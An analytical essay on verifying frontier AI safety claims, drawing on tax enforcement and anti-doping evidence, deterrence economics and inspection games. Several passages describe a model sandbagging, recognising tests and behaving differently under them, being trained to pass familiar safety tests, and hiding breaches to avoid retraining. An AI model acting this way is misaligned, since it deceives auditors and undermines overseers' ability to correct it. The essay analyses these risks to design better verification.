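# Self-disclosure and independent detection in verifying frontier AI, with evidence from tax and anti-doping

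## What is being verified and who might conceal it

Verifying frontier AI means checking what companies say about the safety of their most capable AI systems. "Frontier" covers general-purpose systems close to the state of the art, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the limit at one year behind it. Developers test these systems before release, report the results in a "system card", and commit to written safety policies. Customers, insurers and governments mostly have to trust what developers tell them, because the evidence is held inside the company. Anyone who wants to check can ask the developer for the evidence or gather it independently. Tax authorities and anti-doping agencies have used both methods for decades, sometimes against people who were hiding something, and researchers have tried to measure how much each method misses.

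### Three kinds of claim

A safety claim is a developer's statement about its own practices, or about what a model can or will do. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists many things an outsider might want to confirm, from the details of a training run to the uses of the finished system. For catching concealment, these fall into three kinds, based on where the evidence lies.

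Some claims concern procedure, meaning that the developer does what its own rules require. An example is "we ran our full set of biological-weapons tests before release, and nobody waived the result." The developer knows whether this is true, and the people involved leave evidence in logs, emails, minutes and colleagues' memories. The UN Scientific Advisory Board counts compliance with declared testing protocols among the things outsiders could verify now or in the near future.

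Other claims are about whether the model has a certain capability or tendency at release, such as "This model cannot guide a novice through making a nerve agent." The developer may not know whether such a claim is true. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that many properties of frontier models are hard for even their developers to verify directly, because the techniques for reading a model's inner workings are not yet reliable enough. An honest company can therefore make a false claim of this kind.

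The remaining claims concern later behaviour, such as "The assistant our customers use in June still refuses what the January version refused." After release, developers adjust models and the software around them, and users find new uses for them. A correct audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, according to Brundage and colleagues. They describe outside assessments, as of December 2025, as one-off snapshots, and say companies often update their systems without giving assessors access to repeat the work.

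Readers can easily mistake proof of one kind of claim for proof of another. If a company proves that it ran a test, they may conclude that the model is safe, even though the test may have been a poor one. Claims about procedure look like the easiest of the three kinds to check, yet Brundage and colleagues find that outside assessors concentrate on the technical systems, often on the model alone, and seldom examine how the organisation behaves.

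### Two possible concealers

On an ordinary tax return the person who might be hiding something is the person who signed it. With AI there are two candidates.

The developer has an obvious motive to conceal problems with a model, since it has a product to sell and a release date to meet. It can choose tests that make the model look good, soften a bad result, or give assessors a different version from the one it releases. The model itself might also conceal problems, even if nobody at the company intends it to, because training can produce a system that answers differently under test than in use. Brundage and colleagues expect that more capable systems will pose greater risks from intentionally deceptive outputs and be more likely to score low on purpose. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, would allow it to behave this way only when doing so is advantageous.

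Both are cases of strategic concealment, which means hiding a breach in a way adapted to how the checker looks for it, and which is a harder problem than error. Any competent cross-check will find a bank account that a taxpayer forgot to declare, but a taxpayer who has studied which accounts the authority can see will use one it can't. Brundage and colleagues build this distinction into a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. The auditor can rule out significant deception by the company only at the top of the scale, and Brundage and colleagues judge the upper two levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. That definition refers to the company's deception, so a model that misled both its developer and the auditor would be a further problem.

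A verification regime that works against a developer concealing something may fail against a model doing so, and vice versa. An inspector who arrives unannounced and copies a developer's test logs could well expose a bad result that the developer left out of its system card. But if the model had underperformed on purpose, the logs would be authentic and complete, and their conclusion would still be wrong. Secret tests run by an outside laboratory may catch a model that behaves well only on familiar-looking tests, but they achieve nothing if the company has supplied the wrong model. Whistleblower protection, one of the routes to verification that the UN Scientific Advisory Board names, can help reveal only facts that some employee knows.

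A developer's interest in helping the checker also depends on who is concealing the problem. A developer deceived by its own model has some reason to help, at least until the findings threaten a launch, while one hiding its own breach has no reason to.

### Self-disclosure, independent detection and mixtures

Under self-disclosure, the party being checked supplies the evidence about its own conduct, while under independent detection someone else gathers it, with or without that party's help.

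*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) supports self-disclosure because developers already hold much of the safety-critical information, and governments cannot decide what to regulate without it. The paper's list of things to report includes near misses, early signs of dangerous capabilities, and internal safeguards that failed or were never adopted. An outsider would struggle to find most of these unaided, but they are also the items a developer has most reason to omit. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about letting a manufacturer certify itself under commercial pressure. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes the self-reporting duties in recent EU, US and Chinese measures but holds that such reporting does not replace external oversight.

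Most working regimes combine self-disclosure with independent detection. A tax return is self-disclosure, but the tax authority backs it with audits and with third-party reporting, meaning routine reports from someone who deals with the taxpayer, such as an employer. Elite athletes disclose where they will be. The Hong Kong anti-doping body's rules, *Whereabouts Submission*, require athletes in the top testing tier to give an overnight address for every day of the quarter and to name a daily 60-minute slot, between 5 a.m. and 11 p.m., when a tester will find them. The International Testing Agency (ITA) reminds athletes that testers may still come at any hour. Three missed tests or faulty filings within 12 months count as a doping violation in themselves, with a ban of up to two years.

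Tax and anti-doping both combine self-disclosure with independent detection, but they differ in what the checked party discloses. Taxpayers report their income, which is the fact being verified, and the tax authority then looks for reasons to doubt the report. Athletes report where testers can find them, and the evidence comes from their samples, not from their word that they are clean. A system card resembles a tax return. A standing duty to give outside testers access to whichever model is in use would resemble an athlete's filing, and would leave a dishonest developer with less to lie about.

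### How income tax and anti-doping are organised

In the United States, individuals declare their income to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) on a yearly return. Employers withhold tax from wages and report those wages to the IRS separately, so the agency can compare the two figures. The IRS audits some returns, and its National Research Program audits a random sample to measure overall compliance. The agency uses these audits and other data to estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax that people and businesses owe and the tax they pay on time. The IRS's *Tax gap estimates for tax years 2014-2016* put the gap at $496 billion a year, with about 85% of tax paid voluntarily and on time. Returns that understated the tax accounted for $398 billion of the gap, late or missing returns for $39 billion, and tax reported but not paid on time for $59 billion. The IRS (2024) projected a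 gap of $696 billion for 2022. Johnson reports in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that an update due in autumn 2025 was late.

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) writes the common anti-doping rules, while international sports federations, national agencies and the organisers of major events do most of the testing. WADA's *World Anti-Doping Code* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027; until then, as Sport Integrity Australia notes, the 2021 edition applies. Under the new Code, any athlete may have to give a sample at any time and place, although testers who come between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. should have serious and specific suspicion unless the athlete has agreed to those hours. The anti-doping organisation chooses the laboratory, which WADA must have accredited or approved. Under strict liability, a banned substance in the sample is a violation whatever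 the athlete intended, and intent or fault affects only the penalty. Laboratories may store a negative sample and analyse it again later with better methods. Officials can also prove doping without finding the drug, for instance from the Athlete Biological Passport, a record of an athlete's blood and steroid markers over time.

### What a check can miss

Judging any such check takes a few standard measures. The table applies an imaginary test to 1,000 cases.

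| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In breach | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Innocent | 9 | 891 | 900 |
| Total | 49 | 951 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of the population in breach, whether caught or not, which here is 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Sensitivity is the share of real breaches that the test flags, here 40 in 100, or 40%. Specificity is the share of innocent cases that the test does not flag, here 891 in 900, or 99%.

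An observer who sees only the bottom row will conclude that about 5% of the population is in breach, half the true figure. A pass is also weak evidence of innocence, since it lowers a subject's chance of being in breach only from 10% to a little over 6% (60 in 951). If prevalence fell to 1%, the same test would flag 4 guilty subjects and about 10 innocent ones, so most flags would be wrong. A checker therefore needs to know the prevalence as well as the quality of the test to interpret a result, but concealment hides the prevalence.

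The detection window is the time after a breach during which a test can still reveal it. The standard example is erythropoietin (EPO), a hormone that makes the bone marrow produce more red blood cells. Athletes inject a synthetic version so that their blood carries more oxygen. *Serum Proteomic Changes after Randomized Prolonged Erythropoietin Treatment and/or Endurance Training* reports that a single dose stays detectable in urine for about three days, and a longer-acting related drug for about seven. If an athlete injects the shorter-acting drug once in a 30-day month and is tested once on a random day, the chance of detecting that breach, called the detection probability, is at most one in ten, however good the laboratory is.

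Sensitivity and specificity are hard to measure from real cases because nobody knows who the undetected dopers are. Heuberger, van Eenoo and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem in *Sensitivity and specificity of detection methods for erythropoietin doping in cyclists* by giving 48 trained cyclists weekly injections of EPO or a placebo for eight weeks. They collected blood and urine samples seven times and compared the test results with the list of who had received the drug.

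### Why tax and doping are instructive

In both fields, people adapt to the checks they face. The review *Altitude and Erythropoietin* recounts that athletes switched to very small, frequent doses of EPO when laboratories learned to detect it. In one experiment it describes, ten athletes took such doses twice a week for eight weeks and none was detected, although the researchers collected no samples after the injections stopped. *The Critical Power Model as a Potential Tool for Anti-doping* adds that performance stays improved after the drug is no longer detectable, so an athlete can stop in time to pass a test and still benefit.

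The tax evidence suggests the same thing, but less clearly. According to Johnson, taxpayers report wages, which their employers also report, with 99% accuracy. Where there is little or no third-party reporting, as with some farm and rental income, the net misreporting rate is about 55%. People seem to hide income where the tax authority cannot see it. Some of the difference must come from honest mistakes, though, and the GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a review by the US Congress's audit office, notes that the IRS lacks the data to separate these from evasion.

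Both fields also estimate how many violations they miss, using more than the cases they catch. In athletics, researchers surveyed 2,167 competitors at two championships in 2011 with a method that protects the anonymity of each answer. *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports* reports that an estimated 43.6% had doped in the past year at one event and 57.1% at the other, while drug tests came back positive for 0.5% and 3.6% respectively. These figures are not fully comparable, since the survey covered a year and every banned method. Surveys also probably undercount doping because they require athletes "to be honest about engaging in dishonest behavior" (*Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing*). In tax, the IRS statistically corrects its random audits for what its examiners overlook, and GAO reports that the correction raises the estimate of tax lost to individual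 underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion.

Applying any of this to AI is an inference, and each part needs to be tested separately. Brundage and colleagues draw their lessons from financial auditing, aviation, food and product safety, and penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break into a system, but not from tax collection or anti-doping. Some differences weaken the comparison. The IRS can draw a random sample from a vast number of returns, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, too few for the same statistics. A model's answers might also change because it is being tested, unlike the chemistry of a urine sample. Other differences help the tester, who can copy a model and run the same test on it a thousand times, which is impossible with an athlete.

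## When reporting one's own breach pays

Economists model the decision to hide a breach as a bet. In Gary Becker's 1968 theory of crime, an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance of getting caught and the severity of the punishment. Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied this reasoning to income tax in 1972. Later economists extended it to offenders who can confess and to inspectors who choose how often to inspect.

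### Evading tax as a bet

Suppose a taxpayer leaves one dollar of tax off a return. With probability p the tax authority finds out, and the taxpayer then pays the dollar after all, plus a penalty of f dollars. Otherwise the taxpayer keeps the dollar. The evasion saves one dollar and costs p(1 + f) dollars on average, so a risk-neutral taxpayer, meaning one who cares only about the average outcome, evades whenever

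p(1 + f) < 1

A taxpayer who dislikes risk will evade less tax, but still some, because even a cautious person gains from a small enough bet at favourable odds.

American figures make the odds look very favourable to evaders. The United States Code's *Imposition of fraud penalty* (2022) sets the civil penalty at 75% of the tax fraudulently underpaid, so f is 0.75. The IRS's *Compliance presence* puts the audit rate for tax year 2021 at 0.9% for people reporting incomes of $1 million to $5 million. If p is 1%, evading a dollar of tax saves the whole dollar and costs 1.75 cents on average. For incomes above $10 million, the audit rate was 6.6%, but the average cost is still less than 12 cents. At this penalty, the authority would have to catch 57% of evaders to make honesty the better bet. If it caught only 1%, the penalty would have to be 99 times the evaded tax. Evaders also run a remote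 risk of prison, since the IRS completed only 1,085 criminal investigations into tax crimes involving legal income in fiscal year 2025.

Americans pay about 85% of their tax voluntarily and on time, even though this arithmetic implies that nearly everyone should cheat. *Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance* (Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues, 2014) lists three explanations economists have offered for this "compliance puzzle": third-party reporting makes the real chance of detection much higher than the audit rate, people may overestimate the risk of being caught, and some people pay because they think they should.

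If honesty accounts for most of the compliance, detection matters less than the formula implies. Dwenger and colleagues measured honesty separately by studying a tax that nobody enforced. The Protestant church in one metropolitan region of Bavaria asks its members to work out their own local church tax, between €5 and €100 a year depending on income, and to transfer the money. The church has a legal right to compare the payments with state tax records but had never used it. The researchers made that comparison, so they knew what each person owed. About 20% of members paid at least the full amount, and most of the other 80% paid nothing.

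The researchers and the church then randomly varied the letters sent to almost 40,000 members. Announcing that the chance of an audit was zero changed little, so the honest members had probably not been paying out of a mistaken fear of audits. Announcing real audits made evaders pay more and had no significant effect on members already paying in full. Appeals to morality and social norms generally had weak effects.

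The 20% figure comes from a small church tax, and nothing suggests that a fifth of AI developers would be honest without enforcement. Companies also face pressure from investors and competitors that churchgoers do not. But the experiment is a good reply to the objection from honesty. Honest and dishonest people faced the same rules, and the church could not tell them apart without checking. The threat of checking improved compliance among the dishonest without noticeably discouraging the honest, although Dwenger and colleagues describe the wider evidence on whether incentives crowd out honesty as mixed.

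### What a confession may cost

Someone who has already committed a breach can still own up. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added this choice to the theory of deterrence. An offender who stays silent faces a sanction s with probability p, and so an average loss of p × s. A report costs a certain amount, r. A risk-neutral offender reports only if

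r ≤ p × s

If the sanction for a breach is 90 and the authority finds one breach in ten, staying silent costs an offender 9 on average. An offender who cares only about money will therefore report only if reporting costs at most 9. If the authority finds one breach in a hundred, that limit falls to 0.9. If there is no chance of detection, the offender will report only if reporting is free or earns a reward.

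Kaplow and Shavell identify two advantages of self-reporting. The authority does not have to find the people who come forward, and those people accept a known, smaller sanction instead of risking a larger one. Neither advantage increases what an offender expects to lose by committing a breach. If the authority reduces the sanction for reported breaches to attract more reports, offenders lose less. Someone who gains 10 from a breach and receives a sanction of 0.9 for reporting it still keeps 9.1. If the authority raises the sanction for reported breaches above p × s, the expected sanction for staying silent, the reports stop. A calculating offender therefore never expects to lose more than p × s, with or without the option to report, and only better detection or a heavier sanction for unreported breaches can raise that limit.

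Self-disclosure therefore depends on independent detection and cannot replace it. If a regulator cut inspections because it was receiving many candid reports, it would remove the reason for making them. It can, however, focus inspections on those who disclose little. One of the church-tax letters did something similar, announcing a 50% chance of an audit for anyone who paid less than a set amount and no audit for anyone who paid more. Dwenger and colleagues found that this letter raised evaders' payments much more than letters that gave everyone the same chance of an audit regardless of what they paid, even though some of those letters also put the chance at 50%.

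Concern for its reputation can make a company less forthcoming than the formula implies just as easily as it can make it more forthcoming. Suppose that news of a breach costs a developer 50 in lost business, whoever reports it, and that the sanction for a concealed breach is 90 as before. Even if the regulator waives the whole sanction for confessing, the developer still loses 50. If the probability of detection is 10%, staying silent has an expected cost of 14, a tenth of the combined 140. The probability of detection would have to reach about 36% before confessing cost less than staying silent.

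If a breach has a 10% chance of being detected, confessing pays only if exposure would cost the developer at least ten times as much in total as confession, because an undetected breach costs it nothing. Customers might contribute to that difference by forgiving a confession and punishing a cover-up. A confidential report to a regulator would avoid much of the damage to the developer's business but leave the public uninformed.

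### When the inspector also has a choice

The detection probability has so far been fixed, but an authority decides how often to look based on how much cheating it expects. Economists analyse this as an "inspection game", in which an actor decides whether to commit a breach while an inspector decides whether to audit. Suppose that a breach gains the actor 10 and that an audit always finds a breach if there is one. An actor who is caught forfeits the gain and loses 90. Each audit reduces the inspector's payoff by 1, and catching a breach adds 20.

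The game has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone, only when both players act partly at random. If the actor always complied, the inspector would save money by never auditing, and the actor could then breach safely. If the actor always breached, the inspector would always audit, and the actor would do better to comply.

If the inspector audits with probability q, an actor that breaches gains 10 with probability 1 − q and loses 90 with probability q. An actor that complies gains and loses nothing, audited or not. The actor is indifferent between breaching and complying when 10(1 − q) = 90q, which gives q = 10%. If the actor breaches with probability b, an audit brings the inspector 20b − 1 on average, so the inspector is indifferent between auditing and not auditing when b = 5%. In equilibrium, the inspector audits 10% of the time and the actor breaches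 5% of the time.

Doubling the penalty to 180 changes the actor's equation to 10(1 − q) = 180q, and the audit rate falls to about 5.3%. The breach rate stays at 5% because the inspector's equation contains only the inspector's own costs and rewards. With a heavier penalty, the inspector audits less often, until the expected payoff from breaching is the same as before. As the table shows, the breach rate changes only with the cost and quality of audits or the value of catching a breach.

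| Change to the starting values | Audit rate | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 5% |
| Penalty rises from 90 to 180 | 5.3% | 5% |
| Audit cost falls from 1 to 0.5 | 10% | 2.5% |
| Value of a catch rises from 20 to 40 | 10% | 2.5% |
| Audits find only 80% of breaches | 12.5% | 6.25% |
| Audits find only 20% of breaches | 50% | 25% |

When audits are poor, the inspector needs more of them and has less reason to pay for each. If they find fewer than one breach in ten, every actor breaches, even if all are audited.

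Economists dispute how far the result about penalties holds outside the model. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) treats it as a paradox that undermines deterrence policy and offers an answer from evolutionary game theory. Simpler changes to the model also avoid the paradox. An inspector who keeps a share of the fine gains more from each catch when the penalty rises, so the breach rate falls. An inspector required by law to audit slightly more than 10% of the time would deter every calculating actor, but the legislature would have to keep funding audits that found nothing. Even in the ordinary equilibrium, 19 audits in 20 find nothing, so a low yield is a poor reason to cut an audit budget.

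*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a case closer to the audit of a technology company. An auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 internal controls and has an 80% chance of spotting a fault in any control it inspects. The auditor catches a given fault 32% of the time in one audit and about 69% of the time over three annual audits. The book recommends raising the 80%, or choosing the eight controls more cleverly, instead of hiring more auditors. The arithmetic alone does not support that recommendation, since perfect inspection of eight controls would catch the fault 40% of the time, while inspecting 16 controls at the existing quality would catch it 64% of the time. The recommendation depends on cost, because automated checks are nearly free to repeat, unlike inspections by auditors.

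### Where the premises fail for a developer

These models assume that actors know the odds of detection. Taxpayers can look up the IRS's published audit rates by income, but a frontier developer has little evidence for estimating its odds, because there are few such companies and outsiders have inspected them only occasionally. This uncertainty need not weaken deterrence. Dwenger and colleagues cite survey evidence that taxpayers tend to overestimate both the chance of an audit and the fines. However, a company with a legal department will probably estimate better than a taxpayer, and it will learn more from each inspection.

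Sanctions also have to be large enough to deter a breach. In the inspection game, a penalty of nine times the gain is enough if the inspector catches one breach in ten, but if the inspector catches only one in a hundred, the penalty has to be 99 times the gain. At that lower rate, if releasing a model a month early were worth $100 million to a developer, the penalty would have to reach $9.9 billion. Legislators seldom allow penalties that large, and the AI disclosure laws don't allow them either.

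Environmental regulators have the same difficulty, yet factories often comply even though the expected fines are low. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) describe an answer that Harrington proposed in 1988. If an agency inspects firms more often after catching them in a breach, a firm that breaks the rules risks years of closer scrutiny as well as a fine. It may then comply even when compliance costs more than the expected fine in any one period. This could work on AI developers, since they release models repeatedly and delays to future launches might hurt them more than a fine. It still requires an agency that catches the first breach and can afford the extra inspections.

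The premise that offenders know about their own breaches is more doubtful. A taxpayer who hides a bank account knows that it exists, but a developer decides which tests to run, and one that has never tested whether its model can help someone make a nerve agent may not know that there is a problem to report. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a test would reveal a reportable problem, and that reporting it costs 9. Running the test then adds an average reporting cost of 1.8 to the price of the test. If the law excuses problems that the developer did not know about, skipping the test avoids both costs, so a duty to report known problems, on its own, gives the developer a reason not to test.

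Strict liability, as in anti-doping, removes the reward for staying ignorant. If an outsider has a 10% chance of finding the problem and the sanction is 90 regardless of what the developer knew, the expected sanction for a problem is 9. A developer that skips the test therefore faces an expected sanction of 20% of 9, which is again 1.8. Testing also gives it the chance to fix the problem before release. A regulator could instead make the test compulsory, but the developer may then choose an easy version. Brundage and colleagues include Goodhart's Law in their glossary for this reason. When a metric becomes a target for compliance, people work on the metric and neglect what it was supposed to measure.

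The last premise, that the actor cannot influence p, also fails badly. Heyes (1994), in *Endogenous Inspectability*, points out that a polluting firm can spend money to make itself harder to inspect. One of his examples is the "sanitised area", a clean part of the plant that exists only for inspectors to look at. If one of a plant's 20 outlets is illegal and an inspector samples five, the chance of finding it is 25%. Adding 20 clean dummy outlets halves that chance.

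Heavier sanctions make spending on concealment more worthwhile. With a sanction of 90, cutting the detection probability from 10% to 5% saves an offender 4.5 on average, and with a sanction of 180 it saves 9. A regulator that raises fines without improving its inspections may therefore encourage better concealment. Developers are unusually well placed to conceal breaches because they hold the logs, control access to the model and know which tests outsiders tend to use. The AI counterpart of a sanitised area would be a set of well-known safety tests that the developer had trained its model to pass.

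The failures matter most for claims about what a model can do. The theory fits claims about procedure fairly well, as long as someone has a real chance of detecting a breach.

### Whether anything can deter a model

A model has no money to pay fines. The nearest thing to a sanction is a training signal. Developers score a model's outputs and adjust its parameters so that low-scoring outputs become less likely. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the economics of deterrence to this process. It uses "incentive" in a narrow sense. A signal gives a model an incentive to do something if it makes that behaviour more likely, even if the model does not reason about rewards.

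In Agarwal and colleagues' setup, a "solver" model answers questions and an "auditor" model challenges some of the answers. The gain from a breach is the solver's bias, left by earlier training, towards answers that are persuasive but wrong. The equilibrium has the same form as the inspection game's, and the solver's rate of misbehaviour depends only on the auditor's rewards. With the numbers used above and no penalty for false alarms, that rate is again 5%. But the equilibrium is not stable for models that learn gradually, so they added a controller that keeps adjusting both models' rewards during training.

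One experiment tested this on a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. The solver could write a program or decline, and the auditor could write one test meant to break the program. Over 80 rounds of training, the share of problems on which the solver submitted a wrong program fell from 62% to 29%. It stayed at about 60% under three simpler training methods. On a separate set of problems, the solver submitted a wrong program for 57%, against 84% for a solver trained with a fixed reward for correct answers. Part of the improvement came from declining more often, and the solver completed fewer of those problems than the fixed-reward one. Each result comes from a single training run.

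Declining to answer is a mild form of self-disclosure, since the model in effect admits that it cannot do the task. The reward for declining mattered a great deal. When the researchers trained a solver without an auditor and rewarded it for declining, it declined almost every task.

A training signal can therefore partly substitute for a sanction, but only under conditions that outside verifiers seldom have. Agarwal and colleagues ran every program against tests with known answers, so they could penalise even the errors that the auditor missed. For most safety claims, nobody has such tests. If training penalises only what the auditor catches, it discourages the misbehaviour that the auditor recognises and may strengthen the rest.

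After release, only the developer can be fined, and it may respond by retraining the model or withdrawing it. A model that could foresee retraining and act to avoid it would, somewhat like a taxpayer, have a reason to hide a breach whenever detection seemed unlikely.

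## Self-reporting in tax and sport

Tax authorities can measure how truthfully people report because they can audit returns and compare declared income with actual income. There is less evidence on athletes, since nobody can audit a season of training in the same way.

### The Danish audit experiment

The cleanest measurement comes from a Danish experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 income-tax filers, reported in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011). The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of the filers and did not audit the rest. The next year it sent letters to randomly chosen people in both halves, warning some that they had a 50% chance of an audit and others that an audit was certain.

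A Danish tax return arrives mostly filled in. Employers, banks and pension funds report what they have paid each person, the tax authority enters those figures, and the taxpayer corrects them or adds to them. These third parties report about 95% of income. Auditors found that taxpayers had left out about 0.3% of the income that third parties reported, compared with about 40% of the income that nobody else reported. Because third parties report most income, Danes failed to declare only about 2% of their income overall. These figures count only the undeclared income that auditors could find, and audits often miss work paid in cash.

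Taxpayers who had been audited declared more self-reported income the following year, as did those who received a letter threatening an audit, especially if the letter said the audit was certain. Neither the audits nor the letters changed the income that third parties reported. This counts against the explanation that the gap in accuracy between the two kinds of income arises only because business owners are more willing to gamble than salaried people. If honesty had kept the third-party figures accurate, the same people's self-reported figures should have been accurate too, and threats would not have raised them.

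Kleven and colleagues also found that sex, age, marital status and church membership were weak predictors of evasion compared with whether a person had any income that nobody else reported. Higher marginal tax rates increased evasion of self-reported income only modestly. Most Danes were therefore unable to cheat, rather than unwilling. This is consistent with evidence from the Bavarian church tax, which had no third-party reports and which only about a fifth of members paid in full.

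### American misreporting by visibility

US data show the same pattern in more detail. The IRS calculates a "net misreporting rate", which is the amount taxpayers understate, minus any amount they overstate, as a share of what they should have reported. Its estimates for 2014–2016 group income by how much of it third parties report.

| Third-party reporting | Typical income | Net misreporting rate |
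|---|---|---|
| Nearly all, with tax withheld | Wages and salaries | 1% |
| Nearly all, no tax withheld | Interest, dividends, pensions | 6% |
| Some | Capital gains, partnership income | 15% |
| Little or none | Sole traders, farms, rents, royalties | 55% |

Withholding probably explains part of the drop from 6% to 1%, because an employee who hides a wage also gives up the credit for tax the employer has already sent to the government. But the American table is weaker evidence than the Danish experiment about what causes the difference, because taxpayers weren't randomly assigned these kinds of income and a farmer's accounts are harder to get right than a payslip.

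The newest American estimate of the tax gap is the $696 billion projected for 2022. Johnson breaks this into $539 billion from understated returns, $63 billion from unfiled returns and $94 billion that taxpayers declared but did not pay on time. The government will eventually collect about $90 billion of the total, so roughly 13% of all tax owed will never be paid.

The IRS concluded that taxpayers' behaviour had not changed since 2014–2016, because the tax gap had grown about as fast as the economy. But the projection relies largely on audits of 2014–2016 returns, adjusted to 2022 filing patterns, so it would have had difficulty detecting whether people had become more willing to hide income. The misreporting rates also date from 2014–2016.

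### Why a second record works

Employees and employers both report wages to the IRS. An employee would like the reported wage to be low, but the employer deducts wages from its taxable profit, so it wants the figure to be at least as high as the true one. A computer can compare the two reports at almost no cost, so a hidden wage is almost certain to be detected, even where the IRS audits fewer than 1% of returns.

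The protection disappears when both parties gain from the same lie. A householder who pays a plumber in cash usually cannot deduct the cost, so has no reason to keep a record and may get a discount for not asking for one. An employer and employee can also agree to leave part of a wage off the books and share the saving. Such agreements are harder to keep secret in large organisations, because more people know about them. Suppose each person who knows has a one-in-a-thousand chance of telling the authorities in a given year. The chance of the secret coming out that year is then 0.2% if two people know and 63% if a thousand do.

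Taxpayers can also get around an accurate second record without anyone's help, by changing a figure that it does not cover. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) documents this in Ecuador, where firms list their purchases from each supplier when they file for value-added tax. The tax authority could calculate a minimum for a firm's revenue by combining the purchases its customers reported with card sales, customs data and bank records. About 24% of company returns declared less than that minimum.

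In 2011 and 2012 the authority emailed almost 8,000 notices to firms with such discrepancies, asking them to amend returns for earlier years. Those years were over, so firms could change only what they had reported. Only 19%, 11% and 16% of firms filed an amendment in the three rounds of notices. Some emails never arrived, but ignoring a notice also carried fairly little risk. Ecuadorian law let the authority prosecute a firm for failing to amend only if it had delivered the notice by hand, which it could not afford to do.

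The firms that did reply admitted what they knew the authority had found, and they guessed low when they were not told the amount. Two rounds of notices stated the revenue that the authority had calculated. In those rounds, more than a third of the firms that amended their returns declared exactly that amount, and firms that raised their reported revenue added 93 cents for each dollar of discrepancy. The remaining round mentioned a discrepancy without giving its size. Only 6% of amending firms in that round declared the authority's figure, and those that raised their reported revenue added 36 cents per dollar.

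The firms that adjusted their revenue also raised their reported costs, by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue. Tax is due on profit, so the authority gained very little. For each dollar of discrepancy in the notices, they declared less than four cents of additional profit. The item they increased most often was "Other Administrative Costs", which is hard for an outsider to verify.

Some of those costs may have been real, since Carrillo and colleagues found that some firms understate both sales and costs, apparently to look small while keeping a plausible profit rate. The researchers doubt that careless bookkeeping explains the rest, because 28% of the notified firms had originally declared no revenue at all and firms offset large discrepancies as fully as small ones. The authority could separate real costs from invented ones only by auditing firms in person, an expense that third-party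 reporting was supposed to avoid.

### Who comes forward, and when

Many countries offer tax evaders a "voluntary disclosure" programme, under which they declare what they hid, pay the tax and a reduced penalty, and usually avoid prosecution. The American programme for foreign bank accounts opened in March 2009, after Bradley Birkenfeld, a former employee of the Swiss bank UBS, revealed that its staff were helping Americans evade tax. A US judge had authorised the IRS to demand customer records, and UBS eventually agreed to hand over 4,450 of the 52,000 names the government wanted.

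An evader who entered the 2009 programme owed six years of unpaid tax with interest, a penalty of 20% of that tax, and a further 20% of the value of the hidden assets. For a $1 million account on which the owner had evaded $60,000, the total was $272,000 before interest. An evader who stayed out of the programme risked prison and a penalty of up to $500,000 for a single year of wilfully failing to report the same account. About 15,000 people came forward in the first round. By 2014 the IRS had counted 45,000 disclosures, which had brought in $6.5 billion.

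Johannesen, Langetieg and colleagues (2019), in *Taxing Hidden Wealth*, found a larger group that the official count left out. Americans with more than $10,000 abroad must report their accounts every year. About 40,000 US residents a year had been filing a first report, and in 2009 the number rose to about 90,000. Only around 15,000 of the extra 50,000 had joined the programme. The others made what tax lawyers call a "quiet disclosure". They began reporting the account without admitting earlier evasion and, in most cases, without correcting earlier returns.

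The researchers could not see directly who had been evading tax, and some of these people had probably only learned of the reporting rule from the news. But the increase was 200% among US residents with accounts in tax havens and 65% among those with accounts elsewhere. There was little change among Americans living abroad, who have ordinary reasons to hold a foreign account. The number of new filers with accounts in the Cayman Islands rose from about 300 to about 4,500. New filers also began declaring more investment income, which suggests that they had not been paying the tax before.

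People who chose the full, expensive disclosure were more likely to have large accounts and to hold them in Switzerland, where the American investigation was under way. Quiet disclosers could reasonably expect the IRS to pursue someone else first. They reported accurately from 2009 onwards but still concealed the earlier years.

The American figures cannot separate the effects of the threat of exposure, the reduced penalties and the publicity, because all three arrived together. *International tax evasion, state purchases of confidential bank data and voluntary disclosures* (Bethmann and Kvasnicka, 2026) studies a case in which the threat changed separately. Germany has a permanent disclosure procedure. Between 2010 and 2014, the state of North Rhine-Westphalia bought ten sets of leaked Swiss bank data, and news of the purchases came out at irregular intervals. Each news report raised an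 evader's chance of detection, while the terms of disclosure stayed the same.

Disclosures involving Swiss banks were 254% higher in the month after such news than they would otherwise have been, and 212% higher in the second month. The effect had faded by the fifth month. The researchers found no significant increase in the month before the news. German internet searches for "voluntary disclosure" rose in the month the news broke, slightly ahead of the filings. The researchers attribute 11,298 of the state's 22,487 disclosures over the period to the purchases, and estimate the extra revenue at €576 million, compared with less than €20 million spent on the data.

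Because the state shared its data with the rest of Germany, Bethmann and Kvasnicka had no unaffected region for comparison, and the figure of 11,298 depends on how they modelled the underlying trend. The timing of disclosures is harder to attribute to other causes. In January 2015 Germany tightened the rules and raised the cost of confessing, and the state's finance minister expected disclosures to fall. Instead, they surged one month after news of another data purchase.

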